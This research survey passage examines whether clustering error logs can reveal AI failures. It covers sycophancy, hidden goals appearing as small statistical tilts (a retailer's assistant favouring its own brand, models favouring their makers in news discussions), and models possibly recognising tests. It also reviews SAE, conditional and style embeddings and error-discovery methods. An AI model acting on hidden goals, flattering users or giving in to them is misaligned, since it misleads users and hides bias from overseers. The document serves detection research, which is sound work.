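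Sycophancy is probably more than one behavior. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) refers to an earlier taxonomy that separates giving up a correct fact from conforming to a user's opinion. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such divisions inside models. They found distinct directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement by subtracting average activations without each behavior from average activations with it. Adding one of these directions to the activations could strengthen or weaken that behavior without affecting the other two. This held across model families and sizes.

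If Vennemeyer and colleagues are right, a developer who finds a cluster of flattering answers and trains against flattery may leave sycophantic agreement unchanged. But their experiments changed activations rather than retraining the model, and retraining against one behavior might also affect the other.

The two behaviors also differ in how easily a reader can detect them from one text. Excessive praise is usually visible, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was flattering enough for ordinary users to notice. Anthropic's behavioral audit defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, which a judge can often recognize by reading. A capitulation like the one about alcohol in a stew is visible too, because the conversation contains both the correct answer and its reversal. Sycophantic agreement is harder to detect in a single answer to a question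 where either reply would look reasonable. A grader has little reason to mark such an answer as an error, so it may never enter the log that the developer clusters.

### A hidden goal as a tilt over many conversations

A hidden goal is an outcome that a model promotes without saying so and without the user asking for it. Researchers have planted such goals, for example by training a model to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training. A model that pursues a hidden goal only slightly may never give an answer that is wrong in itself.

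Suppose a retailer builds a shopping assistant that often has to choose between the retailer's own brand and a rival's. In this invented case the two are equally good for every request, so an impartial assistant would recommend each of them half the time. Over 10,000 conversations, 250 on each of 40 topics, the assistant recommends the retailer's brand in 55%. The distance from one half, in standard errors, is

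z = (0.55 − 0.50) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

A z of 10 would almost never occur by chance. Within one topic, however, the standard error is √(0.25 / 250), or about 0.032, so z is only about 1.6. An impartial assistant's answers would favor its maker at least that much by chance in about 6% of topics.

One conversation is almost no evidence of a tilt, because the tilted assistant is only 1.1 times as likely as an impartial one to recommend the retailer's brand. It made 5,500 such recommendations, 500 more than an impartial assistant would have, but nothing in the transcripts identifies which 500 are the extra ones. A grader who reads the transcripts one at a time has no grounds for calling any of the recommendations an error.

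If the developer counts recommendations topic by topic, a cross-topic failure can look like a few unrelated local ones. Testing 40 topics requires a stricter cutoff, a z of about 3, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. On average, about three of the 40 topics would exceed it. The developer might conclude that the assistant has a problem with printers, mattresses and luggage, write training data for those, and never learn that the other 37 topics have the same bias.

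The calculation depends on two assumptions that may not hold for real data: that the conversations are independent, and that an impartial assistant would score exactly 50%. If the conversations came in 1,000 groups of ten near-identical requests, and the assistant answered every request in a group the same way, z would drop from 10 to about 3.2. In real use, the developer also doesn't know in advance what an impartial assistant would score.

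Brand preferences can arise without any goal. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always favored certain brands when the products were otherwise identical, probably because of what the models had learned about those brands in pretraining. The brands lost this dominance once the products differed at all in quality. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), an audit of commercial recommendations from an AI search tool, found that global suppliers dominated the answers to English questions, but the same model named a local supplier in every run when the question was in the local language. A retailer's share of recommendations could therefore change because its customers began writing in a different language, even if the assistant stayed the same.

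A fair baseline thus requires a control, such as other companies' models answering the same requests. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) included this control in a test of 21 real models from seven AI companies. They had the models discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and judge models scored how favorable each response was. Because some stories are more damaging than others and some models are more favorable about everything, they estimated an effect for each story, model, judge and template. They then tested whether a company's models were still more favorable about their own company than these effects would predict.

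Models from four of the seven companies were more favorable about their own company than about the others. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favorable about their own company and entirely unfavorable about the others. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. The researchers shuffled the leftover variation a million times, and almost no shuffle gave effects as large as these. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Differences in the models' knowledge cutoffs did not explain the result, and neither did favoritism by the judges, who were not told which model had written a response.

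Some of the answers would seem acceptable if read individually. In one story, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and a Claude model advised keeping the subscription and treated the delay as a matter of service quality. That answer would be defensible for any company. Finke and Casper conclude that normal interactions cannot reveal the bias toward Anthropic and that detecting it takes fairly large statistical tests.

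The tilt does not prove that the models have a goal. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained for it, it might be a side effect of something like training on employees' writing, or a model might have come on its own to protect its maker's reputation. Their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. In all four companies, the newest and most capable model showed the least tilt. This may be an improvement, or those models may have more often identified the prompts as a possible test.

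Unlike the shopping assistant's errors, the errors in this case are not scattered. The answers are all about xAI, so an embedding could easily put them in one cluster. But the cluster would look like ordinary talk about xAI until someone compared it with answers from other companies' models about the same stories. Error clustering would still miss these errors because no grader flagged them.

Hidden goals also leave cues, such as the small share of responses in which Claude models disclosed their conflict of interest. A reader or an embedding could pick up that disclosure. A strong bias is easy to find too. Detecting the shopping assistant's bias at a z of 3 takes 900 conversations, but about a dozen would be enough for an assistant that chose the retailer's brand 95% of the time.

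### Embedding a comparison instead of a text

The argument from identical texts describes only the worst case, so detection from one text can sometimes work, though it is not guaranteed. Lies and mistakes usually appear in different contexts, such as a system prompt with an instruction to lie. A classifier or an embedding can use these differences, but how much they help has to be tested and will vary with the model and the setting.

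A developer can also embed something other than a single text. If two answers to matched prompts are on the same topic and only one of them shows the behavior, subtracting their vectors in the linear model x = t + b·u + e gives

x₁ − x₂ = b·u + (e₁ − e₂)

Subtracting one embedding in a pair from the other cancels the topic but doubles the noise variance. If the behavior shifts vectors in a similar direction in every topic, the differences from cooking, tax and medicine could form a cluster. The developer should embed only the answers, because the prompts in a pair always differ in the user's stated opinion, whether or not the assistant is sycophantic, and that difference could easily hide any sycophantic difference between the answers.

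A grader's critique can do much the same job, as long as the grader sees both the pressured and the neutral answer and doesn't mention their topic.

Both approaches require someone to create the comparison first. A log of ordinary use contains few matched pairs, so the developer must run the model again and decide what to vary. Varying the user's opinion will reveal sycophancy but not a preference for the retailer's brand. The developer therefore needs a hypothesis about the failure, whereas much of the appeal of error clustering was that it didn't require one. By the time a grader can write the critique, the comparison has already revealed the failure, and clustering mainly helps to sort such failures by kind.

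Comparing a pair of responses does not help much when a model only slightly favors one brand. If the developer swaps the two brand names in a request and runs it again, a changed recommendation will mostly reflect random variation. The preference shows up only when the developer counts recommendations across many responses.

| Failure | Evidence needed to detect it | When it would cluster after all |
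| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie about a fact | The statement, plus consistent answers to neutral questions | The developer embeds reasoning or critiques that mention the mismatch and leave out the subject |
| Lie about facts given in the prompt | The prompt and the answer together | Critiques describe the contradiction, or most cases come from one system prompt |
| False claim about the model's own work | The claim, plus the code or record of actions | Critiques compare the two, or the cases share one kind of task |
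| Capitulation after an objection | The whole conversation | Critiques describe the reversal and leave out the subject |
| Flattery | Often one text | Stock phrases of praise make up much of the embedded text |
| Sycophantic agreement in a single answer | Answers to users with opposite views | The developer embeds differences between paired answers |
| Favorable treatment of the maker | Other companies' models discussing the same events | It clusters by subject already, but looks like a failure only beside the comparison |
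| Weak tilt toward a product | Counts over many conversations and a fair baseline | A grader marks the favored recommendations as errors and they are concentrated in one topic |

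## Experiments on texts whose topic and manner are known

Some failures that occur across topics leave visible marks in the text, such as stock praise or a reversal after the user objects. Researchers can test whether such marks form clusters by using texts whose topic and manner they already know. Manner means how an author says something, including tone, style and the way of setting out an argument.

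The clearest tests vary topic and manner independently. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (2023), for example, describes a synthetic dataset with all 64 combinations of four topics, four writing styles and four languages. In an ordinary collection, topic and manner often go together. If most of the poems are about love, a cluster of love poems might reflect either the form or the subject. When every combination occurs, researchers can see which property the clusters reflect.

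None of the experiments uses dishonest answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about dishonesty. If clustering misses a writing style that any reader would notice, it will probably also miss a dishonest habit that changes the wording less. Finding the style would be weaker evidence that clustering can find dishonesty, because it could still miss a lie worded exactly like a mistake.

### A reader model's features as an embedding

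Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare two kinds of embedding. The usual kind is dense, which means that nearly all of its numbers are nonzero and no single number has a clear meaning. Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. For the activation vector x at one token, the SAE computes

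a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and then reconstructs x as W_dec a + b_dec. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many active features, so each entry of a tends to respond to one recognizable concept. An embedding of a text takes three steps:

1. A language model, called the reader, processes the text. Here it is Llama 3.3 70B.
2. The SAE turns the reader's activations at each token into 65,536 feature values.
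3. For each feature, the embedding keeps the highest value that occurs anywhere in the text.

A language model labels a feature by describing the difference between ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't. Keeping the highest value instead of averaging preserves a feature that is active in only one sentence of a long conversation.

To cluster texts, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature is present in each text. The similarity of two texts is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. An analyst can also name an axis of interest, such as tone, and keep only the features whose labels resemble it.

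In an invented example, a conversation about stew activates four features: cooking, wine, user objection and change of answer. A conversation about blood pressure activates medicine, dosage, user objection and change of answer. An ordinary recipe request activates cooking, wine and recipe. The model gives in to the user in both the stew and blood pressure conversations, but they share only two features out of six, a similarity of 0.33. The stew conversation and the recipe request share two out of five, or 0.40, so they score as more similar because of their topic. If the analyst keeps only the features about disagreement, the stew and blood pressure conversations have a similarity of 1, and neither shares a feature with the recipe request.

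The features describe Llama's representation of the text, not the internals of the model that wrote it, so they can't be used to distinguish a lie from a mistake in the same words. Running an SAE on the audited model is a different method.

### News paragraphs, math solutions and film plots

For their most controlled clustering test, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write 960 news paragraphs that varied in four ways:

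- topic: health, technology, sports or politics
- sentiment: positive or negative
- time framing: past, present or future
- writing style: factual or narrative

They then tried to cluster the paragraphs by each property in turn. The SAE embeddings, filtered for that property, separated the paragraphs well every time. The dense embeddings gave topic clusters, as did embeddings from Instructor-Large, a 2023 model that accepts an instruction about what to attend to.

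Sentiment and style have only two values each, so each value should cover about half the paragraphs. The dense clusters did not form around even these common properties, and they would be less likely to form around a dishonest habit found in 8% of errors. The SAE's success is less informative about real logs, because the paragraphs were made to differ on exactly these four axes and the researchers knew which axis to ask for.

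The second test used real data: 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by what the problems were about: time and distance, money, or counting objects. Instructor-Large produced almost the same three groups, although it was instructed to represent step-by-step reasoning style. SAE embeddings using the 500 features most related to step-by-step reasoning grouped the solutions by how they were written. One cluster used words like "first" and "then", another used connectors like "so" and "since", and the third went straight through the calculations.

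These solutions had no correct grouping to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to assign each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions, and counted how often it chose the cluster that the solution came from. Clusters from the dense embeddings generally scored higher, at 0.42, 0.94 and 0.98, against 0.75, 0.55 and 0.73 for the SAE clusters. One likely reason is that a solution can easily contain both "first" and "so", while few problems are about both money and beads.

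In the dense embedding space, the dense clusters were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random groups of solutions, while the SAE clusters were only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter. The dense vectors may therefore contain a little information about how a solution is written. But the writing may also vary slightly with the type of problem, and this measure cannot separate the two explanations.

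When no axis was named, dense embeddings grouped short film descriptions by genre, while SAE embeddings with all their features grouped them by phrasing. The descriptions in one cluster began with "A" or "An", and those in another began by naming the main character. An error log clustered this way might yield a group of answers that open with "Certainly". As with removing topic directions, the property that dominates in place of topic may not matter to anyone.

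Jiang and colleagues then tried to cluster the descriptions by how they portray characters. Instructor-Large still tended to group them by genre. The SAE clusters were new, including one of heroes fighting a powerful antagonist, but they were hard to recognize from their descriptions. The SAE clusters scored from 0.17 to 0.71, compared with 0.34 to 0.87 for Instructor-Large. Guessing among five clusters would score about 0.2.

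### Texts about a property and texts that have it

The difference between the two kinds of embedding is especially clear in search. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", the dense embedding returned a text that discussed such loops and described the model's memory as "getting corrupted", while the SAE embedding returned a text that was itself stuck in a loop, repeating the French words "de la peur et". Similarly, a developer who uses a dense embedding to search an error log for lying could get conversations about lying rather than ones in which the model lies.

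This example comes from a larger test on six collections of 10,000 texts each, including chatbot responses, reasoning traces and scientific abstracts. SAE embeddings generally matched or beat the alternatives. They did best on text from language models, which resembles the chat data used to train the SAE. The strongest dense method used a language model to expand each query into several phrases. Combining it with SAE embeddings worked better than either alone, so the dense vectors evidently held useful information that the SAE features lacked.

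Jiang and colleagues also tested a method that, unlike search, requires no query. It looks for pairs of features that occur together unusually often although their labels have little to do with each other. They hid ten generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the combinations. A language model that looked for correlations in the whole collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

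Finding an unnamed pattern in 1% of the texts is close to what a developer wants from error clustering. But the planted patterns paired two specific properties, such as slang and baseball. The method would find a failure spread evenly over topics only if the failure was associated with some other property, such as a certain kind of user.

Manner is easier to find when there are already two sets of texts to compare. Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones and looked for the features whose frequency changed most. The top features matched the intended tone with an average score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.78 when asked directly for the main difference. GPT-5 did better when the texts differed in film genre instead of tone, scoring 0.90 against 0.75 for the features.

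### What limits SAE embeddings

Targeted clustering, like a test with matched prompts, requires a hypothesis about what is wrong, and this is its most important limit for finding unknown failures. Without an axis to target, the SAE clusters of varied chatbot responses often looked much like ordinary clusters, with groups such as explanations in German and answers naming capital cities.

Naming the axis is not always enough either. Jiang and colleagues tried to recover human labels for sentiment and emotion in tweets, but both SAE and dense embeddings failed, and they found no combination of queries and number of features that worked. They attribute this to SAEs learning to reconstruct activations, not to measure similarity. If an SAE has many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, clustering may split the sad tweets from one another before it separates sadness from surprise.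 It could likewise split types of apology before it separates capitulations from other errors.

The available features also depend on the data used to train and label the SAE. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, the company that built the SAE, had removed many harmful features. If so, the missing features could include some of those most relevant to finding misbehavior. SAE embeddings also take more compute than dense ones, and the Goodfire service accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text, too few for many long conversations.

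Labels can be used instead of a named axis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* describes a method that trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict a given outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe them. With the grader's verdict as the outcome, a developer could learn how errors differ from accepted answers without having to guess the difference in advance. Errors that the grader accepted would be wrongly grouped with the correct answers.

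### Embeddings that follow an instruction

Instructor-Large often fails to follow instructions about manner, but stronger dense embedding models do better. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Yamada and Zhang, 2025) introduces PonTE, which prompts a language model to express a text in one word with respect to some condition, such as its emotion. The embedding is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before the word would appear.

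One experiment clustered Amazon reviews labeled with both product category and rating. The reviews "This camera is one of my favorites" and "Best fish I have ever had" belong to different categories but have similar ratings. The scores below are V-measures, which reach 100 when the clusters match the labels exactly.

| Embedding | Match with product category | Match with rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
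| Unsupervised SimCSE, no condition | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, one word, no condition | 9.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, one word, with condition (PonTE) | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| E5, a dense model trained to follow instructions | 37.4 | 37.6 |
| GTE, a dense model trained to follow instructions | 38.3 | 36.8 |

E5 and GTE had the highest scores in both columns, so a suitable dense model can group the same reviews by subject or by evaluation. Without a condition, Llama's clusters matched ratings much better than categories, although topic usually dominates. This is probably because the natural one-word summary of a review is a verdict, such as "great".

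Conditioning also helped with emotion, raising the same Llama model's score on a set of tweets from 31.7 to 45.9. This result is better than that of Jiang and colleagues, who reported a failure on a different set of tweets.

However, Yamada and Zhang chose the wording of each condition by checking the resulting clusters against validation labels, and they told the algorithm how many to make. A developer looking for an unknown failure can do neither. Compressing a text into one word also loses detail. When the condition was a person's attire, two image captions both became "Formal", although human judges had rated the attire as quite different. If the condition were honesty, a persuasive lie could well become "honest".

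### Dense embeddings trained for style

An embedding model can also be trained to capture manner. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) test 40 models on 96 datasets where style matters, such as those for telling authors apart. Most of their style models learned by placing texts from the same author close together and texts from different authors further apart.

When clustering texts by style, STAR, an embedding model built for style, had a V-measure of only 25.9 out of 100. Embeddings trained for meaning did worse. E5-large-v2 reached 11.1 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 2.7, although Qwen3 is one of the best models on a standard benchmark of general embeddings. All three models produce dense vectors, so the weakness of general embeddings on style comes largely from what they were trained to do. But even embeddings built for style usually failed to form clean clusters.

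The gap was smaller when the task was to judge whether any two texts in a dataset had the same label. Chance on this task is 50; STAR scored 64.6 and all-mpnet-base-v2, a general model, scored 60.4. General embeddings therefore retain some information about style, even when it is too weak to determine how texts cluster.

Part of the style models' success also came from topic. In judging whether two passages had the same author, STAR scored 88.4 when topic could help but only 58.3 when the passages shared no content. LISA, another style model, fell from 84.4 to 47.9, roughly chance. CISR, which was trained on pairs of texts by one author on different topics, did best on these hard cases, with 65.6. An embedding meant for cross-topic failures therefore needs to be tested on unseen topics, just as a probe does.

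In a small test of finding texts by the same author, the dense style embedding model LUAR-CRUD ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. A developer could in principle train an embedding to group dishonest answers in the same way, but this would require examples of dishonesty from many topics, and those examples could be used to train a probe directly.

### The gap between clusters and classifiers

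Varekamp (2021), in *Are Classes Clusters?*, used embedding models that are now old to measure how much information clustering leaves unused. He took 1,000 short texts from each of 29 categories of Amazon products and 40 categories of news. For each dataset, he ran k-means with as many clusters as categories and named each cluster after its most common category. He then trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the same embeddings and compared the two methods by F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

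Across four neural embedding models, average scores were between 0.10 and 0.29 for k-means clusters and between 0.42 and 0.56 for classifiers. The gap was largest for vectors of weighted word counts, on which a classifier scored 0.55, about as high as on the neural embeddings, but k-means scored only 0.07.

The categories in Varekamp's test were topics, which general embeddings are supposed to capture best. Part of the gap comes from categories that scored zero because they were never the most common one in any cluster, and a rare failure would have the same problem. The test does not measure how large the gap would be for manner. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained classifiers to predict linguistic features from frozen embeddings. With the general models named above, the classifiers were right 43% to 49% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equal groups. The models' clustering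 scores were far lower, but they came from different datasets and a different measure, so the size of the difference is not meaningful.

### Sensitivity to a false statement

A false statement is closer to dishonesty than a writing style is. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) gave an embedding model 8,327 texts, each with a faithful rewrite in different words and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as a magnesium surface changed to beryllium. The near-copy's embedding was closer to the original's in 99.58% of cases, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrite.

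The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their similarity scores. But the near-copy still scored 0.12 higher on average among the quarter of rewrites that expanded the text least. The experiment used one small model with 80 million parameters, and larger models may do better.

Adeola then trained the model to put the faithful rewrites closer. After training, it did so in 29.4% of cases, up from 0.4%, but it got worse at other tasks. In a search for rewrites of the same content, the share of correct texts among its nearest neighbors fell from 98.8% to 88.4%.

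These results suggest that a false deadline will usually be very close to the correct one in embedding space, and that clustering will group answers by subject whether or not they are true. They don't test lying, because the altered texts have no speaker who knows the truth. The original model's vectors were more useful to a classifier. Given the embeddings of two short texts and the difference between the embeddings, logistic regression correctly classified the second text as following from or contradicting the first 87% of the time. The classifier may have relied partly on wording typical of contradictions in that dataset, and it needed labeled pairs and a reference text for each comparison.

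## Experiments on error clustering with benchmark failures

Benchmark questions come with reference answers, so researchers can collect a model's errors on them and check which patterns clustering recovers. Early experiments mainly used image classifiers. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues built 1,235 test settings with planted failures. In each, a classifier did badly on a group of similar inputs, for example because that group was rare in its training data. Domino groups the inputs using their embeddings, their true labels and the classifier's predictions. It correctly identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

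*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfEmbed, which groups errors by the training examples that most influenced them. If the same mislabeled training images led a classifier to misjudge a boat and a bridge, the two errors could be grouped together even though the pictures look nothing alike. This method comes closer to grouping errors by cause, but it requires the model's weights and training data.

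A group of real errors can still mislead readers. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed people such groups and asked them what the model was bad at. Some groups had a clear theme and a high error rate, although the model did not do badly on the theme as a whole. For example, if an assistant gets 12 of 400 questions about stew wrong, clustering its errors may produce a group of 12 stew errors, even though the assistant answered the other 97% correctly. Developers therefore need to compare each cluster with similar questions that the model got right.

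### Whether errors concentrate in a few patterns

Error clustering is useful only if errors repeat, and in some domains they clearly do. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) tested five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote functions in TypeScript and in MLIR, a language used by compilers. They also wrote chemical formulas for molecules and summaries of workplace dialogues. An automatic checker found the bad outputs and sorted them by type of error. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote short programs, called filters, that recognize common errors while the model is still writing.

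Across the 20 combinations of model and domain, the three most active filters caught a median of about 37% of the bad outputs, with a range of 0% to 75.5%. The 0% was for Gemma 3 12B on TypeScript, where there were only 25 errors to learn filters from. One filter looks for just three operators that do not exist in MLIR and triggers on 35.0% of the invalid functions from Qwen2.5 7B.

Frequent errors can also hide rarer ones. Before filtering, 260 of 500 TypeScript programs by Qwen2.5 1.5B failed with the same syntax error. After the first round of filters, only 7 did, but another type of error rose from 23 cases to 51. That was enough for GPT-5.4 mini to write an effective filter for it.

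Most of these errors are failures of ability, such as writing code that doesn't compile. In the dialogue summaries, however, an error means that the model revealed private data. This is more a failure of conduct, since a model that can summarize a dialogue can presumably leave out a name. Such leaks often have a standard wording, such as "approved by" followed by a name. Filters learned from one model caught on average 68.1% of other models' leaks, compared with 24.4% of other models' errors in MLIR. Misconduct can therefore be concentrated too, at least when it has a typical wording and the checker recognizes it. Kim and colleagues grouped errors by the checker's categories, so we can't tell from their results whether embeddings would have grouped the leaks.

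In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that errors concentrate much more generally. They expect a system with one purpose and a fixed set of tools and formats to repeat a small number of failure modes, although new kinds can appear without limit across all possible tasks. They assume that T failures contain at most A + σ ln T modes, where A and σ are constants for the domain. If the actual number stays close to this limit, then with their planning value of 1.85 for σ, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. They call this growth rate a postulate and point out that it still needs a direct test, which would count modes in samples of increasing size from one deployment.

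Their evidence comes from published lists of error types, and the length of a list depends partly on how its makers defined the categories. In one list, two types cover 86.35% of failures on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. One is AssertionError, which Python reports when a program's output fails a test. Almost any mistake in a program's logic can cause it, so the label doesn't identify the underlying mistake. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by 83 models into 17 categories. A language model created those categories, following instructions that set a maximum number.

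The failure lists cover code, mathematics, question answering and tool use, which again mostly test ability. Even where a few types account for most errors, embeddings may not group the errors by type. For example, AssertionErrors are very common, but they occur in programs of every kind.

### Recovering failure patterns known to exist

Testing whether discovery methods find real patterns requires knowing which patterns exist, so in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham and colleagues used questions that already had labels. MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school mathematics problems, each assigned to one of 49 educational standards, and MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark divided into subjects. A label counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which covered 11.2%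 of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which covered 37.6%.

The researchers compared four methods:

- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the errors and asks what they have in common.
- D5 also shows GPT-4o questions that the model answered correctly, and asks how the two sets differ.
- IntegrAI clusters embeddings, has a language model describe each cluster, and revises the description using similar questions from outside the cluster.
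- Mapper graphs divide the embedding space into overlapping neighborhoods and merge neighborhoods where errors are common. GPT-4o then describes the result.

Another model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The score is the best rating for each known pattern, averaged over the patterns.

| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
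| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
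| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting averages 3.58 over the seven rows, compared with 2.98 for D5 and 2.89 for IntegrAI. But prompting methods didn't consistently beat embedding methods. D5 also uses prompting but did about as well as IntegrAI, and the embedding-based mapper graphs beat direct prompting in two of six rows.

The known patterns are all school subjects or mathematical skills, which embeddings should capture better than a habit such as sycophancy. Even so, IntegrAI usually scored about 3, which often means that a description leaves out something important. For example, one description that scored 3 mentioned adding fractions when the pattern was adding and subtracting them. The naming step may account for some of the low scores, since the score measures only the final descriptions, not the clusters. The score also doesn't penalize a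 method for describing weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

Stringham and colleagues also tried giving the methods the model's step-by-step reasoning along with its errors, with mixed results. For D5 on Claude 3 Opus, the score fell from 3.33 to 2.42. In cases like this, the descriptions were more often about a problem's complexity than its mathematics. A developer looking for cross-topic failures might welcome descriptions that depend less on subject, but they score lower on this test because its known patterns are subjects.

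In a further experiment, the researchers taught 20 people failure descriptions from an earlier study. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would be wrong. On questions about moral scenarios, however, accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.12, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions. The descriptions led people to expect failures where there were none, as with the image groups that Johnson and colleagues studied.

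### Describing the error before grouping it

Developers can also try to group related errors together by describing what went wrong in each one before clustering. In *PROBELLM*, Huang and colleagues embed each question together with GPT-5.2's description of the error. The answer and the verdict affect the embedding only through that description.

HDBSCAN left between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures ungrouped, depending on the model under test. On Llama 3.1 8B, two earlier methods left 60.9% and 77.2% ungrouped, compared with 37.0% for PROBELLM. The earlier methods also generated different questions, so the embedding may not explain the gap. The clusters were fairly stable across the clustering settings tried. On average, two failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings.

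Some of the grouping probably comes from the way PROBELLM searches for errors. In the main experiments, between 18% and 73% of its questions were variations on an earlier question that kept the same topic. When a model fails a question about spectroscopy, PROBELLM may write several more like it, and the new failures then form a dense group. The variations don't help form a group for a habit scattered across topics, such as giving in to users, because they add more cases on the same topic. Clusters can be very narrow in subject. One for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a detail of spectroscopy.

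Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoid embeddings altogether. ErrorMap, their method, has two stages:

1. A language model reads the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers by other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and gives the first major error a short label.
2. A language model sorts the labels into categories, revising the categories as it sees more labels. It then assigns every error to a category and can divide each category further in the same way.

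Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures from 35 datasets and called the resulting 17 categories ErrorAtlas. The most common category, "Missing Required Element", accounts for 15.56% of the failures and appears in 31 of the datasets. In one case, a model solved an equation but gave only one of its three solutions. In another, a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains, and the model explained what the drug does without listing its inactive ingredients. The errors involve different subjects, but ErrorMap groups them because both answers left something out. The instructions for creating categories explicitly call for this kind of grouping, with "Factual Error" preferred to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge".

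The same instructions limit what ErrorMap can find, because they direct the language model to identify the skill that the tested model failed to demonstrate. A lie about a tax deadline would probably count as a factual error, along with honest mistakes about deadlines. None of the 17 categories is for dishonesty or sycophancy. A developer could rewrite the instructions to include these problems, but would first have to suspect them, and the language model could only use evidence in the record.

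The labels also depend on how the instructions are worded. When the researchers reworded them and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, 25% of the pairs described different errors. Most of the other pairs expressed the same idea, though often one label was more specific or covered only part of the other. A second language model accepted 91.1% of the original analyses, but it only had to judge whether an explanation was right, which is easier than finding one.

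Embedding a description of the error doesn't always bring similar errors together either. The labels "missing temporal specification for midnight setting" and "missing explicit time reference" describe much the same problem, but their embeddings had a similarity of only 0.21. The first label still contains a detail from the original task, the midnight setting.

### Grouping test items by which models fail them

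*FailureScope*, a method by Nicholas Saban, groups test items mainly by outcome signature, the record of which models pass and fail each item. Suppose six models take a test containing the conversation about stew, a similar one about blood pressure, and a tax question. The first three models give in to the user in both conversations, while the first, fourth and fifth get the tax question wrong. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, both conversations have the signature 111000 and the tax question has 100110. The conversations' signatures match exactly even though their subjects differ, and the tax question's signature differs from theirs in four places.

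The method has five steps:

1. Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. He kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models failed.
2. He recorded each task's outcomes as 18 numbers. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks, and he filled those gaps with each model's average pass rate.
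3. He scaled the outcome vector and a text embedding to length 1 and joined them, multiplying the text by α and the outcomes by 1 − α. In the main version α is 0.1. Since distances are squared, outcome differences then count 81 times as much as text differences of the same size.
4. He reduced the vectors to 30 dimensions with UMAP, clustered them with HDBSCAN, and divided any cluster of more than 200 tasks.
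5. GPT-5.4 named each cluster after reading the five tasks nearest its center.

| Weight on text (α) | Clusters | Tasks left as noise | Clusters with tasks from several benchmarks | Silhouette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (outcomes only) | 16 | 20.3% | 81.2% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 (main version) | 25 | 3.0% | 86.7% | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% | 78.6% | 0.28 |
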